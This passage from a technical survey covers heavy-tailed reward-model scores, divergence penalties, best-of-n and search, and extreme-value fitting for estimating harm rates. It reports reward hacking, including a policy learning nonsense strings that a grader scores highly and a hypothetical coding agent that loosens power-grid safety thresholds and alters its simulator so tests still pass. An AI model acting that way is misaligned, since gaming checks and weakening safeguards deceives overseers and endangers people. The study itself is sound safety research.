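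Their main theorem about training assumes that the probability of a score more than $x$ from the average falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/C)^a}$, apart from a constant factor, for some positive $a$ and $C$. The average score then rises by at most

$$C\left(2^{1/a}\left[D_\alpha+c\right]^{1/a}+2\right),$$

where $c$ depends on $\alpha$ and $a$. This includes heavy tails with $a<1$, for which a KL penalty guarantees nothing. It leaves out log-normal and power-law tails, however, and so it doesn't cover the Student's $t$ example.

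A simpler result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, does cover it. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$, where $D_2$ is the order-2 divergence. For the Student's $t$ scores and a $D_2$ of 0.013 nats, that is about 0.2 points. Both results limit only the *proxy* score, so a policy within these limits may still be more harmful than the base model.

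Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, against an even smaller reward model, and used a stronger reward model to measure true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed while the training score kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off.

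The transformation would have made no difference to best-of-$n$, but it changes which score differences matter in training. At power 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so differences between ordinary answers have little effect. The experiment also used the same penalty coefficient at every order. Since the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, higher orders make the penalty stronger, and part of the benefit may come from the model moving less far from its starting point.

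In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from an attack on the grader, a much larger reward model. The policy learned to produce token sequences that this model scores highly even when they are nonsense. The score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but it levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Both experiments support the claim that Rényi penalties restrain the exploitation of extreme scores, but neither labelled outputs as harmful, so any effect on harm is an inference.

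### Why search can push harder than its sample count suggests

Search does not change the model's parameters, but its candidates are not independent draws either. Suppose software generates four continuations at each of ten steps and keeps the highest-scoring one each time. Each step can make a continuation up to four times as probable, so the whole procedure can make an output up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as probable. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but can make an output at most four times as probable.

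Training or search can nearly reach the cap if a harmful output requires an unlikely turn at every step and the grader favours each of those turns. In that case, a base harm rate of one in a million does not guarantee safety. For protection, the developer needs a step-by-step grader that marks down at least some of those turns.

A different complication arises when candidates share text. If software writes 100 openings and completes each in ten ways, it has 1,000 candidates, but ten completions of a brilliant opening will probably all score well. Extreme value theory handles this with the extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1. For a long sequence of dependent scores, each with the distribution $F$, the chance that all $n$ stay below a high level $x$ is about

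$$P(M_n\le x)\approx F(x)^{\theta n}.$$

The highest score behaves as if it came from $\theta n$ independent draws. High scores arrive in clusters with an average size of $1/\theta$.

The index $\theta$ again depends on how heavy the tails are. Suppose each score is the sum of a contribution from the opening and one from the completion. If the opening's contribution has a power-law tail and the completion's has a much lighter one, an extreme opening raises all ten scores together, and $\theta$ is 1/10. If both contributions are normal, two completions rarely reach an extreme level together, so $\theta$ is 1 and the shared opening makes no difference in the limit. At realistic levels, however, it still reduces the effective number of independent draws. At a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean, ten normal scores are equivalent to about eight independent draws if their correlation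 is 0.5, but only about three and a half if it is 0.9.

The effective number of draws for scores may not be the right number for harm. Suppose 1,000 candidates come from 100 openings, with ten candidates per opening, and the opening alone determines whether an output is harmful. If one opening in a thousand leads to harmful outputs, the chance of at least one harmful candidate is 9.5%, compared with 63% for 1,000 independent draws. But when one harmful candidate appears, there are at least ten, any of which could get the top score. The extremal index also doesn't account for selection during a search, because it describes dependent draws from a fixed distribution, and a search keeps moving towards high scores.

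Faria and Smith propose a sampling method, QAlign, that avoids this drift. At each step, it keeps a random-length opening of the current answer, rewrites the rest, and accepts the result with a probability that is greater for higher scores. Successive answers share text, which slows exploration, but with enough steps the samples settle into the same reweighted distribution that RLHF aims for, at a $\beta$ chosen in advance. More computation brings the samples closer to that distribution, whereas a larger $n$ in best-of-$n$ keeps selecting for higher scores. The harm rate of a sampled answer therefore settles at the level given by the odds formula above, which may be high or low.

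### Searching for the widest tail

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, use extreme value reasoning to steer the search itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate several openings, each 100 tokens long.
2. Complete each opening a few dozen times and score the results.
3. Fit the upper tail of a normal distribution to the top 10% of each opening's scores, and use the fitted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to predict the highest score that $N$ completions would reach, $\mu+\sigma E(N)$, where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.
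4. Spend the remaining budget on the opening with the highest prediction, and return the top-scoring answer overall.

Their Theorem 2 compares the search with an oracle that knows every opening's score distribution. If the tails are normal, the search with budget $N$ and $m$ test completions per opening scores at least as well as the oracle with budget $N/2m$, minus an error of order $\log N/\sqrt m$. They also show that in an all-normal model, for large enough $N$, the search beats best-of-$N^{1+\gamma}$. If scores vary as much between openings as within them, $\gamma$ is 0.125, which would make a budget of 1,000 equivalent to about 2,400 ordinary draws.

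In tests on 30 competition mathematics problems with a small Llama model and a budget of 1,000, the procedure reached a total score of 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-1,000. At a budget of 500, choosing openings by predicted maximum gave 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing them by average score. These are reward-model scores, not counts of correct answers, although the problems have checkable answers. Li and colleagues leave errors in the reward model to future work.

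Those errors matter more here than under best-of-$n$, because the search favors openings with wide tails. Since $E(1{,}000)$ is about 3.2, an opening whose completions have mean score 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a prediction of 3.2, and one with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1.5 gets 3.9. These are the harmless and harmful distributions of the running example, so the search would pick the harmful opening and spend the rest of its budget on it. With the paper's settings for a budget of 1,000, it would compare about seven openings. If one opening in a thousand led to harmful outputs and the predictions were exact, the final answer would be harmful about 0.6% of the time, twice the rate for best-of-1,000.

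The wide spread might equally reflect real differences in quality, in which case the search should pursue it. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The predictions are also far from exact, because each uses only the top six or seven of about 66 scores. Picking the highest prediction then favours openings whose tails the fit has exaggerated.

### When an agent can choose among all outcomes

RLHF and search start from a base model that usually behaves acceptably. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that doesn't start from such a model. The agent knows its environment and, among all the outcomes it can bring about, picks the one that maximizes a proxy score fixed in advance. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, an agent rewarded for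 fewer outages loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. A developer can rule out any particular trick after finding it, but there may be far too many to list.

Their Theorem 1 puts a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to perform above a safety threshold. A simple version shows how it works. Let a share $p_{\text{safe}}$ of outcomes be safe, independently of one another, and let each outcome be attainable with probability $a$. Divide the outcomes at random into $1/a$ groups, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. The designer fixes the proxy before knowing which, so its favourite must tend to be safe in every group. Raising the chance that a group's favourite is safe from $p_{\text{safe}}$ to $v$ takes at least $\mathrm{kl}(v,p_{\text{safe}})$ of information, and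 the groups' costs add up:

$$\text{information}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{kl}(v,p_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is the same comparison as in the KL ceiling on harm, but here safe outcomes are the rare ones. Say the designer wants a 50% chance of a safe outcome when only 1% of outcomes are safe and any given outcome is attainable with probability one in a billion. The designer then has to convey at least 2.3 billion bits, and a human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit.

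The result depends heavily on the assumption that the outcomes' rewards are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in Theorem 2, where the agent generalizes perfectly within categories of outcomes but not between them. The result then depends on the chance that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a category. They assume that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, and argue from this that the chance is no larger than for a single outcome.

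The result depends mostly on that assumption. A competent agent can very probably bring about some future in which the grid keeps running, even though it could not produce any particular one exactly, down to each log entry. If a category is attainable half the time, the bound in the example falls from 2.3 billion bits to about five. A bound that low no longer shows that a safe proxy is unattainable, though it doesn't prove that one is easy to write.

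The paper also estimates that fully specifying one outcome could take terabytes. However, the theorem concerns only the bits needed to land among the safe outcomes, which is about 20 bits if one outcome in a million is safe.

Catastrophe is also hard to define. Theorem 1 bases its threshold on what a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) had used this kind of definition in an early version of the March paper. In November, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they called it problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They now compare the result of deploying the agent with two other values, that of what would happen without the agent and that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, such a course of events could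 be replacing a carefully built city with random blocks. The closer an agent's performance comes to the second value, the more catastrophic it is. This makes "catastrophe" easier to define, but Theorem 1 still answers whether optimizing a slightly wrong score leads to one only under its strong assumptions.

The March paper proposes limiting optimization. Its Theorem 3 shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on doing nothing if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to harmless default behaviour. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy and penalty strength exist. It also concerns average value, which can improve while a rare, grave harm becomes more common. If the default behaviour causes that harm one time in a million, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the default could still cause it 9.5% of the time.

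## How can a tail be fitted from few samples, and how far can the fit be trusted?

The examples so far assumed known distributions, but a developer has only a finite list of scores and, for some of the outputs, harm labels. Suppose the list holds 1,000 scores from the base model, and the developer wants to know what score one output in a million would exceed. Counting can't answer that, so the developer has to fit a model to the tail and extend it. The fit uses only the highest few dozen scores. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls the number of scores used, $k$, the effective sample size.

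### Two plots to draw first

A log-survival plot shows, for each score $x$, the logarithm of the share of outputs that score above $x$. An exponential tail gives a straight falling line. A normal tail falls more and more steeply, and a power-law tail flattens out.

*Whether or Where?* recommends drawing this plot for the low-value outputs alone before choosing $n$. If harmful outputs have a true value of 0 and the error is independent, their scores are pure error. The slope the plot settles into then gives $\lambda$, which determines the eventual harm rate. This requires labeled outputs, and the right-hand end of the plot is always noisy. If four outputs score above $x$, that count has a standard error of about two, so the plotted share could easily be wrong by half.

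A quantile plot compares each sorted score with the value a fitted distribution predicts for that rank. If the fit is good, the points lie close to the diagonal. But because both sets of values are in increasing order, even a mediocre fit looks good. Li and colleagues used such plots to check for normal tails in two sets of 5,000 reward-model scores, and found $R^2$ values of 0.996 and 0.999 for the top 20%. An exactly exponential tail would get about 0.98 on the same test.

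### The Hill estimator

If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-1/\xi}$, the logarithms of the scores have an exponential tail with mean excess $\xi$. Hill's 1975 estimator is simply the average of those excesses. With $X_{(1)}$ as the highest score, $X_{(2)}$ as the second highest and so on, it is

$$\hat\xi=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

Suppose the five highest scores are 40, 20, 16, 12 and 10, and $k=4$. The ratios to the fifth score are 4, 2, 1.6 and 1.2. Their logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 0.47 and 0.18, which average $\hat\xi=0.68$, so the tail would fall roughly as $1/x^{1.5}$. The standard error of $\hat\xi$ is about $\hat\xi/\sqrt k$, or 0.34.

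The estimator is poorly suited to reward model scores because it depends on where their zero is, which is arbitrary. Adding 100 to all five scores reduces the estimate from 0.68 to 0.10.

The Hill estimate is also always positive, so it indicates a heavy tail even when there is none. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the true $\xi$ is zero, yet the top 50 of 1,000 draws give an estimate of about 0.26, seven standard errors above zero. Weissman's formula is the usual way to extrapolate from the Hill estimate. To estimate the value exceeded by one draw in a million, it multiplies the threshold by $50{,}000^{\hat\xi}$, because 5% of draws exceed the threshold and that is 50,000 times one in a million. The result is about 50, while the true value is 13.8.

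A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy, and a large one brings in scores that don't belong to the tail. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, propose an automatic rule for choosing $k$ that compares the estimates at different values and allows for the noise in each. Its guarantee holds at finite sample sizes for every tail that behaves like a power law, but it is loose. At 95% confidence and $k=50$, their explicit bound on the random error alone is 59% of $\xi$. Because the rule assumes a heavy tail, it can't be used to test whether the tail is heavy.

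### Peaks over a threshold

The more general method sets a threshold $t$ and looks at the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed it. For nearly every distribution whose maximum has a limit law, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S-t>y\mid S>t)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

which becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The shape $\xi$ is the same number as in the limit law for the maximum, and the scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess. A negative $\xi$ implies a highest possible score, $t-\sigma/\xi$. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold too and leaves the excesses alone, so the problem with the zero disappears.

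The standard way to fit the two parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses $y_1,\dots,y_k$ most probable. A computer searches for the $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that maximize

$$-k\log\sigma-\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\xi$ is fixed at zero, the best estimate of $\sigma$ is the average excess. When $\xi$ is free and above $-1/2$, its estimate has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt k$ and can be badly biased in small samples (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*).

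Suppose 50 of the developer's 1,000 scores exceed the threshold and the fitted scale is 1. One output in 20 passes the threshold, so the one-in-a-million score is the 1-in-50,000 score among the outputs that pass. It lies $(50{,}000^{\xi}-1)/\xi$ above the threshold, or $\log 50{,}000$ if $\xi=0$.

| Shape $\xi$ | Excess of the 1-in-1,000 score | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.2$ | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
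| 0 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 38.5 |

The standard error of $\xi$ is 0.14 if the true value is zero and 0.17 if it is 0.2, so the developer can't reliably distinguish the last two rows with this data. For an 80% chance of distinguishing them, the developer would need roughly 220 excesses, or 4,400 scores.

With $\xi$ estimated at zero, the textbook approximation gives the excess of 10.8 a standard error of 6.9, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from $-2.7$ to 24.4. The negative values are impossible, because they would put the one-in-a-million score below a level that one output in 20 exceeds. Belzile and Davison note that the sampling distributions of such estimates are usually quite skewed, and they use profile likelihood in their example. For each candidate value of the rare score, this method refits the remaining parameter and keeps the candidate if the maximized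 log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. The resulting interval can extend much further above the estimate than below it.

### There is no correct threshold

A low threshold causes errors that more data won't remove. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution, and a developer with unlimited data matches a generalized Pareto distribution to the mean and variance of the top 5%. The fitted shape is $-0.13$, which implies a highest possible score of about 5.2. The fit puts the one-in-a-million score at 4.4, but about one output in 160,000 actually exceeds that level. A higher threshold would reduce the error but leave fewer excesses, and Belzile and Davison want at least 20 or so.

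If the tail above $t$ is generalized Pareto, the tail above any higher threshold $v$ is too, with the same shape $\xi$ but scale $\sigma+\xi(v-t)$. One can therefore check the fit by refitting at many thresholds and looking for a range over which the estimate of $\xi$ stays constant. However, neighbouring fits share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and try most of them on 139 summers of daily rainfall in Padua. Fourteen procedures for the generalized Pareto fit kept between 34 and 663 excesses. Their shape estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall, which a summer's wettest day exceeds about once in 100 years, ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Estimates from procedures in the Hill tradition ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres.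 The lowest can't be right, since 41 days in the record had more than 48.5 millimetres.

The agreement among the first group is limited evidence that the fits extrapolate well, because a 100-year event lies within the 139-year record. For the 100,000-year rainfall, a thousand times further out, the fits with the smallest and largest shapes disagree widely, with one giving roughly 280 millimetres and the other 700. Belzile and Davison conclude that tails usually set in gradually, so there is no "correct threshold".

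### How a light tail can pass for a heavy one

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports these problems in language models. Zhou first scored one model's answers to 2,000 prompts for toxicity, with and without noise added to the model's inputs, and kept the top 100 scores in each condition. The noise seemed to raise the shape parameter $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test rejected neither fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference in $\xi$ shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

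Zhou's power calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two shape parameters near zero requires about $15.7/\Delta^2$ excesses in each group. That is 393 for a difference of 0.2 and 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. If the threshold keeps the top 5% of outputs, getting 1,570 excesses takes more than 31,000 outputs per group.

The shape estimates were also misleading. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and a bounded score can't have a power-law tail. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which estimates how often a random document would outrank the right one in a search engine, rules out positive $\xi$ for that reason. Zhou's unrestricted fits to four models gave shapes between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. When Zhou replaced each probability $s$ with $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ and refitted above a higher threshold, the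 shapes fell to between $-0.18$ and zero. This transformation doesn't change which outputs best-of-$n$ would return.

### Assuming a normal tail

A developer who is willing to assume more can extrapolate with much less noise. The search procedure of Li and colleagues assumes that the density of the scores matches some normal density throughout the top share $\alpha$, and makes almost no assumption about the rest. To be safe, it fits only the top $\alpha/2$. Let $z$ be the level that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$, and let $M$ be the average of the draws that do. The scores in the top $\alpha/2$ then have

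$$\text{mean}=\mu+\sigma M,\qquad \text{variance}=\sigma^2(1+zM-M^2),$$

and solving these two equations gives $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With $\alpha=0.2$, $M$ is 1.755 and the standard deviation of the top scores is $0.411\sigma$. So if the top 100 of 1,000 scores have a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.411, the fit is $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. The predicted highest score is 3.2 for 1,000 draws and 4.9 for a million.

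Their Theorem 1 bounds the error of the prediction. Let $V_N$ be the true expected maximum of $N$ scores and $\hat V_N$ the prediction from $m$ scores. If $m$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$|\hat V_N-V_N|\le c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N\,\log(1/\epsilon)}{m}}+\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^N\right),$$

where $c$ depends on the score distribution and on $\alpha$. The second term is negligible for large $N$. The first grows so slowly that going from a thousand draws to a million raises it by only 41%. In the generalized Pareto fit, by comparison, an error in a shape near zero shifts the predicted score by an amount that grows with the square of the logarithm.

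All of this improvement comes from the assumption. An exponential tail whose top 10% had the same mean and standard deviation would have an expected maximum of 3.5 for 1,000 draws, close to the normal fit's 3.2. For a million draws, the expected maximum would be 6.3 instead of 4.9, and the top 100 scores would often not be enough to tell which tail was right.

### When counting beats fitting

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, ask how many samples it takes to estimate the probability of a high value to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Counting how often the value occurs takes about 480 divided by the probability, so a one-in-a-million event needs 480 million samples. If the distribution is known to be normal, exponential or Pareto, but its parameters are unknown, the required number grows only as the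 square of the logarithm of one over the probability. For a one-in-a-million event under an exponential distribution, a standard approximation gives about 73,000 samples.

The generalized Pareto fit did much worse in simulations by Ahn and colleagues. Even when the data followed that distribution exactly, with $\xi=0.5$, their estimator needed more samples than counting did for probabilities down to about one in a million. In another test, the distribution resembled a power law only far out in the tail. Even with more than a billion samples, the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was off by more than 10% at every threshold they tried. They call this sobering, because people typically use extreme value theory for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, where counting may be more reliable.

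Their estimator probably explains part of the failure, because it takes the shape parameter from a Hill estimator, which has the same problems with zeros and $k$. By the same standard approximation, maximum likelihood would need only about 430,000 samples in the test where the data followed the distribution exactly. Maximum likelihood loses this advantage when the tail only approaches the generalized Pareto form, because adding samples does not remove the error from a low threshold.

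Fitting the wrong family of distributions can be even worse. Ahn and colleagues describe data with mean 10 and variance 2. A normal fit gives a probability of about 4 in a million that a value exceeds 16.3, while a generalized Pareto fit to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times as high.

Counting is often practical for proxy scores because scoring takes only computing time. A developer who cares about best-of-1,000 can usually draw 100,000 outputs and count the high scores directly. The developer can also use the large sample to test an extrapolation, by fitting the tail to 1,000 scores and comparing its predictions with the highest of the 100,000. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test, for extreme rainfall in climate simulations. Such a test checks the fit only up to the highest scores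 in the larger sample.

### One fit for many prompts

Pooling the scores from many prompts gives a developer more data, but it can create a heavy tail that no single prompt has, because prompts differ in how widely their scores spread.

Best-of-$n$ picks among answers to the same prompt, so a tail fitted to scores pooled across prompts can mislead. Suppose every prompt has exponential excesses, $P(\text{excess}>y)=e^{-ry}$, where the rate $r$ varies between prompts according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.45. Averaging over the prompts gives $(1+0.2y)^{-5}$, the generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and $\xi=0.2$. If one output in 20 passes the threshold, the pooled fit puts the one-in-a-million score 38.5 above it, but the correct value for a prompt with the average rate is 10.8. More data would not correct this error, because the pooled distribution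 does have the fitted shape.

The obvious remedy is to fit each prompt separately. *Web Scale on a Budget* fits a threshold and scale for each search query, and *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail shape for each prompt. Each fit then has very little data, since a prompt with 32 sampled answers has only one or two in its top 5%. For the harm rate, the labelled-pool estimator ranks each output only against answers to the same prompt, so it avoids the problem up to the size of the pools.

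### A tail of scores is not a tail of harm

Even a perfect fit to the scores does not determine the harm rate. *Whether or Where?* tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict, without labels, where a limit on $n$ would improve correctness, and found that the prediction was no better than guessing.

To extrapolate harm, a developer has to fit the harmful and harmless scores separately, and uncertainty about $\xi$ can then change the predicted harm rate greatly. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, 5% of each group passes the threshold, and the harmless excesses are exponential ($\xi = 0$) with scale 1. If the harmful excesses have the same distribution, the harm rate stays at 0.1% however high the score. If they have the same scale but $\xi = 0.2$, 14% of the outputs that score more than 10.8 above the threshold are harmful.

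Fifty harmful excesses are too few to tell which of these is true. Collecting even 50 takes about 1,000 harmful outputs, which means drawing a million outputs and labelling the 50,000 that pass the threshold. With those labels, the developer hardly needs the fit, because the pool estimator can use them to give a reasonable direct estimate of $H_n$ for $n$ up to about 10,000.

A labelled sample often contains no harmful outputs. If the base harm rate is $p$, the chance of this in $N$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^N$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. We can then say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$, a bound known as the rule of three. The bound assumes correct labels, and it doubles if the labellers miss half of all harmful outputs.

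A thousand harmless outputs therefore show only that $p$ is below 0.3%. Putting that bound into the ceiling $1-(1-p)^n$ gives a harm rate of up to 26% for best-of-100. To guarantee a rate below 1 in 10,000 in this way, the developer would have to label three million outputs and find no harmful ones.

Labeling only the winners takes far less work. If the developer runs best-of-100 on 30,000 occasions and none of the winners is harmful, the rule of three gives a direct upper bound on $H_{100}$ of 1 in 10,000. This still takes three million draws, but only 30,000 labels. The bound applies to $n=100$ and the kinds of prompts tested, and gives little information about larger $n$.

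### What no finite sample can rule out

If the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 outputs misses all of them 90% of the time. A developer who fits a tail to the 1,000 scores may predict the winning score accurately and still have no evidence of the harm, even with a correct label on every sampled output.

*Whether or Where?* calls such defects "invisible tails". Its $n\delta$ bound on their effect implies that, for any true-value curve, any pool size $K$ and any tolerance, however small, another curve gives the same best-of-$n$ results to within that tolerance for every $n$ up to $K$. As $n$ grows further, the second curve's results eventually return to its own unselected average. So we cannot guarantee from any pool that selection will keep helping beyond the pool's size.

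For harm, the alternative can be worse than a return to the average. Suppose a developer has measured $H_n$ without sampling error for every $n$ up to 1,000. Making the top one in a million outputs harmful would change those measurements by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it would raise the harm rate of best-of-1,000,000 to at least 63%.

The developer can assume, for example, that the harm rate changes smoothly all the way to the top scores, but the labels can't confirm this. Without such an assumption, the developer has to draw more outputs. The developer needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one output from the top 1 in 10,000, although only the few highest-scoring draws then need labels.

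## Are the scores of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Researchers have examined the scores of about a dozen reward models, and nearly all the upper tails look light. However, the largest samples contain only tens of thousands of scores, and none of the measurements separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

### The first measurements

Kwa and colleagues were the first to try to test this, using two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also gave Starling 16,000 short texts that Llama 2-chat had written, each starting from five random tokens. They used quantile plots and Hill estimates to judge whether the scores were heavy-tailed.

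The small model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed. So were Starling's scores for the chat model's texts, apart from a longer lower tail. The Hill estimate did not settle as the number of top scores used to compute it changed, though it should have if the tail followed a power law. The tail also fell faster than that of an exponential distribution.

The results were ambiguous only for Starling on random tokens. Those scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores. That is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because the Hill estimator can give a similar value for exponential data. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the chat model's texts, since nobody would use a generator of random tokens as a base model. Their direct search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme scores, with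 the best string only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores, but it mostly found light ones.

### Tails for a single prompt

Because best-of-$n$ compares answers to the same prompt, the most useful data are many scores for one prompt. Li and colleagues found nearly normal upper tails in two sets of 5,000 scores, each for completions of one unfinished answer to a competition mathematics problem. A small Llama model wrote the completions, and a reward model from the open Skywork family scored them. A normal curve fit the top 20% of scores better than it fit the whole distribution, for which $R^2$ was 0.985 in one set and 0.971 in the other. In histograms for nine more unfinished answers, the upper tails also followed fitted normal curves, although the rest of the distribution was often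 lopsided or had several peaks.

Each of these sets continues a single opening, whereas best-of-$n$ draws a new opening for each output. As with pooled prompts, the combined tail can be heavier than the tail for any single opening if the spread differs between openings. For example, normal scores with a common mean combine into a Laplace distribution if their variances follow an exponential distribution. Li and colleagues exclude this by assuming that all the spreads lie between fixed limits.

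Faria and Smith scored 1,024 answers to each of nine grade-school mathematics prompts and found two humps in the scores for each prompt, which they fitted with a mixture of two normal distributions. They saw the same pattern with three reward models. They suspect that training on comparisons pushes preferred and rejected answers into separate clusters, and that each cluster is normal because a neural network's output is a sum of billions of terms. The second part is doubtful, because the central limit theorem requires terms that are not too dependent on one another, and a network's terms are strongly dependent. They also relied on histograms rather than a formal test. A mixture of two normals always has a light tail, so a heavy tail could show up only as a bad fit at the highest scores, where a histogram of 1,024 answers has almost no data.

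The most formal test is in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. The paper uses six reward models to score a public collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it. For the language model Pythia-12B's answers to problems from the MATH benchmark, it fits nine kinds of distribution to the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. It then applies the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve and gives extra weight to discrepancies in the tails. The table shows how often the test accepted a fit to the scores of incorrect answers for the four Skywork reward models.

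| Skywork model built on | Normal | Student's $t$ | Skewed normal | Skewed $t$ | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 21% | 55% | 52% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 9.4% | 41% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 48% | 67% | 63% | 3.1% |

The normal distribution often fails to fit the scores, apparently because they are skewed rather than heavy-tailed. Student's $t$, which has power-law tails, fits hardly better than the normal. Allowing for skew helps much more, and adding power-law tails to a skewed distribution gives no further improvement.

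However, the test does not reach far into the tail. The paper's likelihood figures imply that each fit used only about 300 incorrect answers on average. Each fit also covers the whole distribution, so the few highest scores have little influence on the result. The paper does not fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the top scores alone.

The true value may not be normally distributed either. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold reward model scored 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. The paper's theory assumes that the scores for a single prompt are normal, but its plots show that they need not be. This doesn't establish that the scores are heavy-tailed, because a distribution that isn't normal can still have a light tail.

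"Tail" can also mean something different in this literature. Hsu and colleagues apply the Hill estimator to scores between 0 and 1, but they measure the gap between each score and the maximum. They assume that the chance of a gap of at most $g$ is about $g^{1/\kappa}$ and estimate $\kappa$. If that formula held exactly, 10% of outputs would score above 0.99 with $\kappa=2$, but only 1 in 10,000 would with $\kappa=1/2$. A large $\kappa$ therefore means that many outputs score just below the maximum. The shape parameter in extreme value theory is then $-\kappa$, which indicates a finite endpoint rather than a heavy tail.

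### Wrong answers vary more, but often downwards

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* also reports the mean, variance and skewness of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. The paper gives these statistics for all six reward models on each of three combinations of benchmark and answering model.

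| Benchmark and answering model | Incorrect answers have the larger variance | Incorrect variance divided by correct variance | Incorrect scores have positive skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 of 6 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 0 of 6 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 of 6 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | 5 of 6 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 4 of 6 |

Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions came from the Skywork model built on Qwen3-4B, on the two MATH sets. The paper interprets this pattern as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent, because if both groups' scores are normally distributed, the top score will eventually come from the group with the larger variance as more answers are sampled.

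But low scores add to variance as much as high ones do. The incorrect answers had the largest excess variance on GSM8K, where their scores had a longer tail on the low side under all six reward models. Much of the extra variance may come from terrible answers with very low scores, which never win best-of-$n$. On MATH with Pythia-12B, the variances for correct and incorrect answers were nearly equal under most reward models, but the scores of incorrect answers more often had their longer tail on the high side, so this may be the more dangerous case despite the smaller excess variance.

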